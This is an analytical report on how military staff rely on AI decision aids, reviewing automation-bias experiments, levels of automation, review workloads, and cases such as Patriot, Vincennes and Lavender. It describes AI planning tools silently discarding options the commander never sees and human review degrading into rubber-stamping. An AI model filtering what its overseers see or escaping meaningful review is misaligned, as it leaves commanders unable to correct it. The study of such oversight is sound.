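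According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations. Reduced aversion does not by itself show that decisions improved. An explanation can improve an officer's decision if it lets her notice, for example, that the only source is a week-old phone record. But explanations can also make people more willing to accept recommendations in general, as in Benk and Miller's experiment on spotting themes. The gap between approval of AI and human recommendations can close because people approve more of the AI's good targets, because they approve more of all its targets, or because they have become more doubtful about the human analysts.

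The results are evidence against the simple view that military personnel approve whatever a machine suggests because it seems objective. Disputed press reports of rapid approvals in Gaza had made that view familiar. Participants who knew of the reports may have wanted to appear careful, but that would not easily explain why they were more careful with the AI than with people.

### Australian officer cadets and labels on video

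The third experiment was about a soldier's decision to fire. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on foot. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

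In one set of clips, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the rules of engagement and the law of war, so the correct decision was to shoot the person aiming a rifle and not the one with a camera.

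Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In the cabin clips, the object the person held had a large effect. The article reports this effect only as model estimates, but a rough conversion to percentages makes it easier to understand.

| What the person held | Correct decisions, sharper video | Correct decisions, less sharp video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rifle (cabin clips) | 93% | 82% |
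| Camera (cabin clips) | 29% | 14% |
| Gun (passer-by clips) | 96% | 98% |
| Phone (passer-by clips) | 94% | 87% |

Participants were nearly always right in the passer-by clips, so correct labels could not help much. In the cabin clips, the estimates imply that participants shot the person with the camera more than half the time, even in the sharper video. Correct labels should have helped most in these clips, but they made no detectable difference.

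Dobos and colleagues conclude that participants trusted what they saw themselves. They argue that this challenges both optimists, who expect such software to save civilians, and pessimists, who expect soldiers to obey it blindly. The camera result makes their finding less reassuring. A soldier who ignores an aid avoids its mistakes but also gets no help correcting her own.

The researchers had told participants that labels could be inaccurate, and they suggest that this warning led some people to ignore the labels altogether. The West Point cadets reacted similarly when the adviser was described as "still undergoing testing". Such a warning lowers reliance on both good and bad labels without helping people tell them apart.

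The experiment was also too small to rule out an important effect. Its 81 participants made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four separate statistical models. If participants given incorrect labels for the sharper cabin clips were right 70% of the time, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that those given correct labels could plausibly have been right anywhere from 57% to 85% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed an increase from 70% to 80%, which would make an aid well worth having.

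### Comparison with older research

Trained pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment stalled after following incorrect displays, while people in the three military experiments mostly ignored or resisted the AI. Differences between the tasks explain much of this apparent conflict.

| Participants | What the aid supplied | Could they check it? | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
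| Airline pilots | Location of ice, or a command | Mainly from how the aircraft behaved | Stalls |
| American cadets | "Friendly" or "enemy" | Yes, in the easier rounds | Switching to wrong advice |
| Israeli personnel | Intelligence about a target | Only through details on the screen | Approval of strikes |
| Australian officer cadets | Labels on objects | Yes, by looking at the video | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |

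A gunner who can already see a rifle gains little from a label identifying it. The pilots could not inspect the tailplane from the cockpit, so when the display was wrong they had little else to go on. Planning a river crossing involves both advice that staff can check and advice that they cannot. An officer with a recent photograph can check a model's description of the far bank as firm, but nobody in the headquarters can check before morning whether the enemy will defend the north, as the model predicts. For predictions like this, the experiment with pilots is probably the better guide, even though it is 25 years old and the pilots were not soldiers.

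The labels were also descriptive, whereas the American cadets received a direct answer to the question they faced. In the earlier experiment on crisis calls, descriptions had less influence than recommendations. The Australian result fits that pattern but can't confirm it, because no participant saw a label that recommended an action, such as "shoot".

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point adviser was wrong half the time, and cadets received its advice on only ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. The Australian participants watched about four minutes of video. Nobody in either experiment had time to grow complacent, as an officer might after using a good planning model every day for six months.

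None of the three studies examined omission errors. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect them, since the adviser always gave advice except in the control condition, where participants had no chance to revise. The Israeli measure covered only strikes that a source had already proposed. Staff could be sceptical of every target a system proposes and still fail to consider one it left out.

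Participants also faced lower stakes than they would in a real operation. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for completing the survey, and the Israeli participants' decisions could not kill anyone. It is unclear which way this biases the results. An officer in a real operation might be more cautious than a survey respondent about a target recommended by an AI because she fears killing civilians, or less cautious because she is exhausted or rockets are landing near her headquarters.

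High stakes also affect planning differently from targeting. An officer who doubts a target can usually decline to strike, which is the cautious choice if many civilians are nearby. The brigade commander, however, has to cross somewhere. If she rejects the model's centre site because many lives depend on the decision, those lives will depend on the north site instead. The Israeli finding that people approve fewer AI-based strikes when collateral damage is high therefore doesn't imply that commanders will reject more AI plans when casualties are high.

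### Which systems officers say they trust

Surveys can reach senior officers who would be hard to bring into a laboratory. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55 years old and had decades of service. He used a conjoint design, in which each person rates a series of invented systems with randomly varied features. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature adds to the rating.

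Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI technology that the army had adopted in a large war against an equal opponent. The versions differed in features such as purpose, precision, degree of human control, and the casualties they caused or prevented. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Feature of the system | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
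| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Used to protect forces | 0.66 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |

Officers trusted AI less when it carried out strikes than when it collected intelligence. They also preferred systems that kept some human control and were subject to international regulation. Lushenko contrasts these results with earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. He also reports that Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations.

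The differences are fairly small. Moving from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by 0.11, less than half a step on the original five-point scale. The officers also knew each system's precision and results before they rated it, but nobody in a headquarters knows these things when the advice arrives.

The scenario in Lushenko's survey describes a military technology based on the ground, in the air or in space, so an officer reading it may well have pictured a drone. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, but the answers are better evidence about which military uses of AI senior officers find acceptable than about whether they would take a model's advice on a decision such as where to cross a river.

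Attitudes toward AI may not predict reliance on it. West Point's cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the civilians were, and also more worried about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to agree. Yet in Kahn and colleagues' model, a person's general beliefs about AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. An army that surveys its officers' trust in AI could therefore learn very little about how they use its recommendations.

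### Testing staff with a language model

Military staff did use a conversational model in the wargames at the US Army War College. The wargames were more realistic than any of these experiments, since the participants worked on plans for days and could ask Donovan whatever they liked. But Wilcox and Metcalf did not count the model's errors or how often the staff accepted them. One team took thirty minutes to notice that a plan ignored its resource limits, which is a single observation of what Kahn and colleagues recorded 516 times.

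One practical reason researchers use aircraft silhouettes instead of planning exercises is that participants can judge many of them quickly. A study needs about 175 decisions with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between following that advice 8% of the time and 18% of the time. Cadets identifying silhouettes can make that many decisions in an afternoon. If a planning team takes half a day over each river crossing, and each plan contains one planted error, each group would need about 175 half-days.

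Testers could shorten this by planting several errors in each plan, as long as catching one would not alert the staff to the others. For example, they could have the model double the speed of the bridging trucks, put an enemy battery on the wrong bank and list boats that the brigade does not own. Language models made similar mistakes in the 2025 trials. With four errors per plan, each group would need 44 plans, or somewhat more because one team's results on different errors are not independent.

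Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and mid-career personnel. They also suggest team experiments to test what happens when standing procedures require staff to trust the algorithm too much. The team experiments could reveal more about decisions in a headquarters, where an officer who doubts the centre site also has to persuade her colleagues.

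## Which planning steps the model is given

The difficulty of objecting to the centre site depends partly on who did the planning. If officers wrote the three plans and a model only compared them, the staff knows what each plan assumes. If the model also read the order, drafted the plans and chose the criteria, an officer with doubts has to challenge work that nobody in the room did. Armies can control this through role scoping, which means fixing which steps of a decision are done by the model and which by humans.

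### From the mission to the order

The US Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, covers it from receiving a mission to finishing the order. A language model could contribute at every step.

| Step | What the model could produce | What a human must know to check it | How an error passes on |
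| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission analysis | Lists of tasks, limits, assumptions and risks | The full order from above, and its purpose | Every plan solves the wrong problem |
| Developing courses of action | Outline plans with units and timings | What the brigade can do, and which ideas the model dropped | Nobody can test or choose a missing plan |
| Wargaming | Enemy reactions and expected losses | How this enemy fights, and what support the model assumed | Wrong losses count as evidence for a plan |
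| Comparison | Scores, weights and a ranking | What the commander values | The wrong plan comes top |
| Approval | A briefing and a recommendation | What the briefing leaves out | The error gains the commander's authority |
| Writing the order | Orders, annexes and timetables | The approved plan in detail | Units carry out the mistake |

The handbook warns that early errors become "increasingly problematic" as planning continues. Suppose the division's order mentions that a second brigade will use the same crossing at noon. The bridge must therefore bear that brigade's heavier tanks, although the order doesn't say so. If the model misses this, it will draft three plans with a light bridge. The wargame tests only whether the first brigade gets across, and it does. The light bridge scores well on speed when the plans are compared, the commander approves it, and the written order matches the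 plan exactly. Officers would have to reread the division's order to find the error, because each later step is consistent with the one before.

A staff-college test shows how software can build in this weakness. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that two students with AI agents finished in two hours, including an hour of setup, while 14 students using standard methods took about five. That is four person-hours against about 70. But the agent that wrote the final briefing had access only to the other agents' output, not the original documents, so it could not have detected a task they had missed. The briefing also lacked risk assessments because the agents' instructions had gaps.

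The article rated the agents' briefing 60% equivalent to the students', or 90% when slides that depended on maps and diagrams were excluded. This scale measures resemblance to the students' briefing, so an agent would also lose points for finding something the students had overlooked.

Officers seem most inclined to use a model at this early step. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in which a small number of students had a language model. They used it most in mission analysis, and more readily outside their own specialties. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise put him in a logistics or information post. Novices have more to learn from the model, but they are also less able to catch its mistakes, and mistakes made in mission analysis affect more of the later planning than mistakes at other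 steps. The evidence comes from surveys and usage rates, so it doesn't show whether the plans suffered.

Doctrine already includes a safeguard: the commander analyses the mission herself while the staff does the same, which helps her judge their analysis quickly. This safeguard is much weaker if she uses the same model as her staff. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the experience, expertise and judgement of the commander and staff among the inputs to the first step, alongside orders and intelligence, but a headquarters can upload only the orders and intelligence documents.

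In wargaming, the way officers describe their own plan can bias the result. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a staff-college test in which a model decided the outcome of each turn. When students gave it a detailed list of friendly actions, the results consistently favoured the friendly side. They then ran two agents in parallel on another plan, and the one that received only the main effort and key tasks gave results the students found more realistic. A staff could easily introduce this bias, because it will always know more about its own plan than about the enemy's.

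Under the handbook, the staff develops the criteria for comparing plans during mission analysis, before any plan exists, so nobody can choose criteria to suit a favourite. A model that produces plans, criteria and scores in one reply removes that protection. The staff can restore it by setting the criteria first and entering them itself. Weighting the criteria is also easy to get wrong. In 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight them.

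Writing the order is the easiest step to hand to a model, because the staff can check the text against a plan it already has. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a staff-college exercise in which a language model played the sender of orders, acting as the headquarters above the students' own.

### The plan the commander never sees

Option pre-selection causes harm while plans are being developed, well before anyone makes a recommendation. For example, a model might work out four ways to cross a river but show the commander only three.

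| Plan | Expected vehicle losses | Brigade across by | Shown to the commander? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge at the centre | 30 | 0400 | Yes, ranked first |
| Bridge in the north | 20 | 0600 | Yes |
| Ferry infantry in the north, then bridge at the centre | 24 | 0500 | Yes |
| Use the neighbouring brigade's bridge | 5 | 0800 | No, too late |

She questions the model's first choice, rejects it and crosses in the north. She would get full marks on any test of automation bias. But the division set the deadline, and she could have telephoned to ask for two more hours. Because the model treated the deadline as fixed, she did not ask, and she lost 15 more vehicles than she might have.

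Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, names this problem in *The Triage Trap* and separates it from automation bias, which concerns only the options a commander can see. The distinction affects the remedy, because teaching a commander to be more sceptical helps her choose among three plans but doesn't show her a fourth that the system left out. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

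However sceptically a commander judges the plans a model shows her, she will miss the best plan if the model has discarded it. If the model keeps the best plan 80% of the time and she always picks the best plan shown, she will end up with the best plan overall 80% of the time. If she recognises it in only 75% of the cases where it is shown, she will end up with it 60% of the time. Training the commander can raise the 75% but not the 80%. To estimate the 80%, an army could have officers plan a sample of problems without the model, then count how often the model discarded their preferred plan for the same problems.

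An enemy can also exploit the way a system filters information. In a training exercise Talbert took part in, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system then ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the man's uneven walk. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates how an opponent could learn what a system tends to filter out.

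Human staffs also discard plans, often in a few seconds of conversation that nobody records. A model could improve on this by listing every plan it rejected with a short reason, such as "neighbour's bridge: arrives 0800". The commander could read ten such lines in a minute and see which limit to question. The list wouldn't help with plans the model never generated.

Which planning steps the model is given matters more as tools produce plans faster. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates and compares courses of action. The Army tried it at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, aiming to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Officers can show what they want by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings. The laboratory's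 account does not report how good the plans were or how the tool chooses which to present.

### How much to automate

Researchers studied this question long before language models. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a dynamic control task under different divisions of labour between person and computer. They separated the task into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

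Automating implementation helped performance most when the automation worked, but people recovered less well when it failed. Automating selection reduced workload and improved situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), but improved performance only slightly. This fits poorly with the common advice to automate the handling of information and leave the choice to people. The result for option generation is a bigger problem for planning tools, because people and the computer did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone.

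The result gives a reason to try having staff and model draft plans separately and then pool their lists. With separate drafting, the commander might also still see a plan the model would have dropped. But a control task is very different from a night of planning, so the result doesn't prove that staff and model should never draft plans together.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later combined 18 such experiments on the degree of automation ("DOA") in a meta-analysis, which they summarise in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage or also covers later stages, such as choosing an action. The researchers found that more automation improved performance in routine conditions but worsened it when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall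 harder.

The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was +0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 when the aid broke down and people had to take over. The correlations were stronger in six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, at +0.68 in routine conditions and −0.90 when the aid broke down.

The −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin group. The method also recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so a slight effect could count as much as a large one. Most of the 18 experiments used students. The direction of the finding is credible, but the numbers are of little help in estimating how much performance a headquarters would lose.

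One of the two Berlin experiments tested wrong advice as well as a breakdown. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to manage faults in a simulated life-support system. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the rest had one of three aids. The first diagnosed each fault, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed. After at least 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

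| Help from the aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 43% |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 50% |
| Diagnosis, list and execution after confirmation | 36% |

With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The clear difference was between having a diagnosis and not having one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without an aid got the same fault wrong. The evidence on whether the form of the advice matters is mixed, because the icing experiment with pilots and the simulated command task both found that wrong advice did more harm when it came as a recommendation.

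The aid was still worth having. Students with one diagnosed nearly every fault correctly when it was right, compared with about 91% for students without one. Suppose an aid is right a fraction *r* of the time, and everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis finds the right one. About 57% of students rejected it, so the aid matches unaided work when

*r* + 0.57(1 − *r*) = 0.91,

which gives *r* = 0.79. Above 79%, the aid helps on balance, if students behave the same way at other levels of accuracy and all mistakes cost the same. In a river crossing they don't, since one bad plan could cost more than several good ones save.

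### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the trade-off with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted harm when something failed did not appear. They advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. In an exchange with another researcher, they went further and argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments on one can't predict performance in the other.

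Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested their claim, because a valve in the plant failed while the software supporting the crews kept working. The study did not measure routine performance, and its measure of situation awareness covered which readings mattered rather than their current values. It may also have had too few crews to detect a difference. Wickens and colleagues added that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, but they accept that the effect's strength in real, complex work is still an open question.

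The objection about the valve is a good one, but both kinds of failure can happen in a headquarters.

| What goes wrong | At the river | Evidence on more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool stops working | The network fails at midnight and officers must finish the plan by hand | Worse on average across nine experiments |
| The tool is wrong | The model puts the enemy's guns on the wrong bank | Mixed |
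| The situation changes while the tool works | The river rises after the plan is ready | No harm in the nuclear study |

An army could prepare for the case in the first row by having staffs complete some plans without the tool. Manzey and colleagues found a small effect like the one in that row when they took the aids away from students. Those who had used the most automated aid controlled oxygen levels slightly less well than at the start, while the others had improved with practice.

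### Four ways to divide the work

If the army wants the model's help with the crossing but wants the commander to keep the decision, it could arrange the work in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | At the river | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judges first | An officer writes "north" before opening the model's advice | A hurried first view may be worth little |
| Model criticises | The staff plans the northern crossing, and the model looks for flaws | The staff may take silence for approval |
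| Several distinct options | The model offers different sites or methods, each with its assumptions | More to read, and the plans may barely differ |
| Reasons for accepting | The commander must write why she accepts "centre" | She can copy the model's reason |

An officer who forms her own judgement before seeing the model's advice has something to compare it with, but she may still compare them badly. In the experiment with law-school questions, people answered before seeing GPT-4o's advice, but when the advice was wrong, those who disagreed with it still deferred to it more than half the time. The recommendation rarely misled the trauma clinicians, most of whom had also formed a view before it appeared. The clinicians knew their subject, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither experiment isolates the effect of judging first.

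Talbert proposes a weaker version, in which the analyst sees the recommendation first and the confidence score only after she has recorded a judgement. This keeps the "94%" from influencing her judgement, but the recommendation could still influence it. Hiding both until then would be a better test of what she thinks.

How much work this takes the staff depends on what counts as a judgement. Writing down a preferred site is quick, but the commander would still have no northern plan to order. To have one ready, the staff would have to start its own plan when the model does.

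**Criticism.** The staff-college wargame shows what a critic can contribute. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model calculated that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength while the enemy fell to 40%, which the students thought too optimistic. When they asked the model why, its answer cited the full air and artillery support in the plan. The students had unconsciously assumed that this support would achieve little.

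| Support in the rerun | Friendly strength remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Weak artillery, effective air support | 65% |
| Effective artillery, weak air support | 70% |
| Both weak | 55% |

The reruns show that the model's estimates moved in a sensible direction, but 75% could still be far too high, so the article goes too far in concluding that the reruns proved the model's logic sound. The useful result was that the students discovered their own assumption, which would have helped them even if the model's figure was wrong. A model's mistakes are also less dangerous when it critiques a plan than when it writes one, because the staff still has its own plan and loses only the time it spends on a false objection.

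Showing the basis for advice can limit the harm when the advice is wrong. *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which 17 people redirected surveillance aircraft with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Performance suffered when the aid was wrong, but somewhat less if the display included the factors that affected its reliability. The study was small, and the aid was not a language model. If the model offers several plans for the crossing, each could state the assumptions it depends on, such as the bridge trucks arriving by midnight.

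If commanders must give a reason only when they depart from the model's advice, the advice becomes directive. Talbert would have whoever authorises a strike state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now, and would pause authorisation if they can't. He also wants challenging a target to be as easy as approving it, since approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five. He concedes that people under pressure will find workarounds and that writing the sentence can become a formality. A language model makes this easier because it can write the sentence for them. The commander could instead cite one fact from outside the model's output, such as a photograph of the target taken that morning.

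People can look at evidence without thinking about it. Manzey and colleagues had warned their students to check the aid's diagnoses, but of the 18 who followed the wrong one, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading. An officer could therefore tick a box marked "I have reviewed the photograph" without having thought about what it shows. It would be better to ask the officer a question that can be answered only from the photograph, such as how wide the break in the bank is.

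Getting planners to use the model is also a problem. Chapa and Cantu found that students often settled questions by talking to one another and ignored the model, and that specialists tended to find its answers redundant. They recommend requiring teams to bring in the model's output at fixed checkpoints, including mission analysis, comparison and risk assessment. If a team finishes its own analysis before each checkpoint, its first judgement will also be independent of the model.

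Practice may improve all four arrangements. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session with about 30 decisions and no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies included such feedback, and three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time. Trained staffs might therefore do better than these experiments suggest, but only if somebody tells them when the model was wrong. Exercises with planted errors can provide that information, which staffs would rarely get from a real crossing.

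### The case for giving the model more

Advocates of a wider role can point to much of the same evidence. More automation improves routine performance, and the life-support aid was worth having even though many students followed its mistake. If people are poor at telling good advice from bad, every extra human check adds delay and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Staff could also spend the hours a model saves on a second plan, which would give the commander more freedom than another review of the first.

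Nichols argues that officers should command agents as subordinates rather than treat them as tools. A commander would give agents a mission and an intent, the purpose that guides them when circumstances change, and let them work without approving each step. He wants the military to qualify agents on real missions, run them on models that units control, and keep humans responsible for the risk. He has tried this as a hobby since 2023, running dozens of agents on computers in his basement. They search for underpriced AI hardware even when he is unreachable.

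Nichols's most useful argument is that agents should be qualified task by task, much as the military certifies units for particular missions. He points out that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. An overall rating would hide this difference. Qualifying agents by task supports carefully defining their roles as much as it supports autonomy, because an agent could qualify to calculate movement times without qualifying to choose a crossing site.

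The comparison with subordinates is weaker on responsibility. Nichols accepts that an agent under command isn't answerable as a person would be, so the commander must take responsibility for every risk. But dozens of agents can make more choices overnight than she could review in a week, and being responsible for those choices doesn't help her find the bad ones. It is also easier to learn from mistakes in his basement, where a poor purchase costs money and soon becomes obvious. A poor crossing plan may go unnoticed until the tanks are in the water.

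Some command practices would still work well with models. One input to planning in the Marine Corps Association's summary is the confirmation brief, in which a subordinate explains how he understands an order before acting on it. An agent told to find a route for heavy vehicles could likewise state that it will interpret "heavy" as 40 tons, and an engineer could correct this to 70 before the work begins. She would still have to check the finished route, since a model can restate an instruction correctly and then fail to follow it.

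Under this approach, an agent that checks roads for load limits could qualify fairly soon, because engineers can test its answers against bridges they have already measured. An agent that screens out plans before the commander sees them would be much harder to qualify, because the testers would first have to agree on which plans were worth showing her.

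## Time pressure, volume and blame

A headquarters can turn an advisory tool into a directive one without changing the software, by giving staff more recommendations than they can check or by making it more trouble to refuse a recommendation than to accept it.

### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

Suppose a targeting tool produces 1,000 recommendations a day and an officer must approve each one. One officer spending 20 seconds on each would finish in under six hours, but at 10 minutes each the work would take about 167 hours, or 14 twelve-hour shifts.

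In a war, the number of reviewers is more likely to stay fixed while the number of recommendations grows. Five officers on twelve-hour shifts have 60 hours a day between them to review those recommendations.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 300 | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.6 minutes |
| 5,000 | 43 seconds |

The screen looks the same in every row. With 72 minutes, an officer can find a recent photograph, call the nearest unit and ask the legal adviser. With 43 seconds, she can read the recommendation and perhaps glance at one image. She may still refuse it, but she would have to base her refusal almost entirely on what the tool shows her.

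Whether the tool stays advisory also depends on what happens to the recommendations the reviewer doesn't reach. If they lapse, the tool is still advisory, and the army misses some targets because review is slow. If her superiors expect a cleared list by evening, approval becomes the default. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official described how this pressure builds, saying that after about two weeks of fighting, forces have worked through the targets they prepared in advance and commanders start demanding more.

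Whether longer reviews are worth the time depends on how many more mistakes they catch. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 10 of those when they spend 20 seconds on each recommendation and 60 when they spend ten minutes. The longer reviews take 161 more hours and prevent 50 more wrong strikes, so each strike prevented takes a little over three hours of an officer's time. That seems worthwhile, if the army has enough officers. But these catch rates are invented, and reviewers who were as bad at telling right recommendations from wrong ones as the people in the civilian datasets would also refuse many valid targets.

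### When refusing costs more than accepting

Suppose each refusal requires a written justification that takes 15 minutes, while acceptance takes one click. Refusing the 100 wrong recommendations would then take 25 hours, more than four times as long as reviewing every recommendation on the list for 20 seconds each.

Blame can matter more than paperwork. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the personal cost to her of accepting a wrong one, *R* the cost of refusing a right one, and *j* the cost of justifying a refusal. Accepting has an expected cost of *pA*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R* + *j*. If she considers only these costs, she refuses when

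*p* > (*R* + *j*) / (*A* + *R*).

| Conditions | *A* | *R* | *j* | She refuses only if *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal blame, no paperwork | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, refusals need a reason | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Less blame for following the tool, refusals need a reason | 4 | 10 | 2 | 86% |

Under the third set of conditions, an officer who thought a target was 80% likely to be a family's house would still approve the strike. Most officers would care more about the family than about their careers, so the calculation shows only which decision the rules encourage. The lower value of *A* is realistic because following an army-issued tool will usually look reasonable afterwards.

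Requiring an equally demanding reason for accepting would cancel *j* and lower the threshold from 86% to 71%. The remaining gap comes from unequal blame. To close it, the army would have to investigate wrong approvals as seriously as wrong refusals.

Some procedures tell people not to intervene in an automated process. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. They keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe take-off, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely.

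This is a directive role, and a sensible one, because carrier launches are alike and the Navy has seen enough of them to know that the computer does better than its pilots. A headquarters that told its staff to follow a planning model's ranking unless they could prove it wrong would be copying the procedure without such evidence. Kahn argues that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to do better because they control their people's training and procedures.

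### Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes how air-defence crews became supervisors of automated systems. Gun crews once fired at aircraft they could see or hear. By the 1970s, a command system called Missile Minder was recommending which unit should engage which threat. The Patriot missile system, fielded in the early 1980s, put some of the decision-making into the weapon itself. An operator could hand over control of an engagement by switching the system from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

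In both Gulf wars, Patriots engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored the system, which is the "act unless vetoed" role. Hawley and colleagues count those engagements as successes. But in 2003, Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The report attributes the system's "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified radar tracks.

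A label such as "missile" is descriptive, but a crew that believes a missile is coming has only moments to respond and little left to decide. To contradict the label, a supervisor also needs to know what is going on around her. Hawley and colleagues warn that supervising an automated system can weaken this awareness. They don't conclude that crews should return to manual control, because incoming threats are too fast for it.

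The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

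The crew probably misread the data under stress rather than considering and rejecting it. Comparing two successive altitude readings would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

An instruction to trust the system might have saved the airliner in 1988, but it would have made the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 more likely. An instruction to distrust the system would have had the reverse effect. In both cases people under time pressure failed to correct a false picture, which came from the crew in the first case and the machine in the second. Neither system used a language model, and both crews had minutes at most, while a brigade planning a river crossing has hours.

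### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts of the war in Gaza by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as an AI system that marked men as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, reviewers mainly checked that the target was male, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

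If that account is accurate, the check was almost useless against the most likely error. It would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a fighter's name or had a relative's phone.

The Israel Defense Forces dispute this account. They call Lavender a database and say their directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Analysts may also have done other checks before or after the 20 seconds. The 20-second approvals remain an allegation by anonymous insiders, since no official inquiry seems to have published findings that would confirm or refute them. No one disputes that the system exists, but its role in any particular strike is not publicly known.

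*Black Box Warfare*, the experiment with Israeli personnel, found no sign of such deference, but its participants didn't spend weeks working through a long list while superiors waited.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

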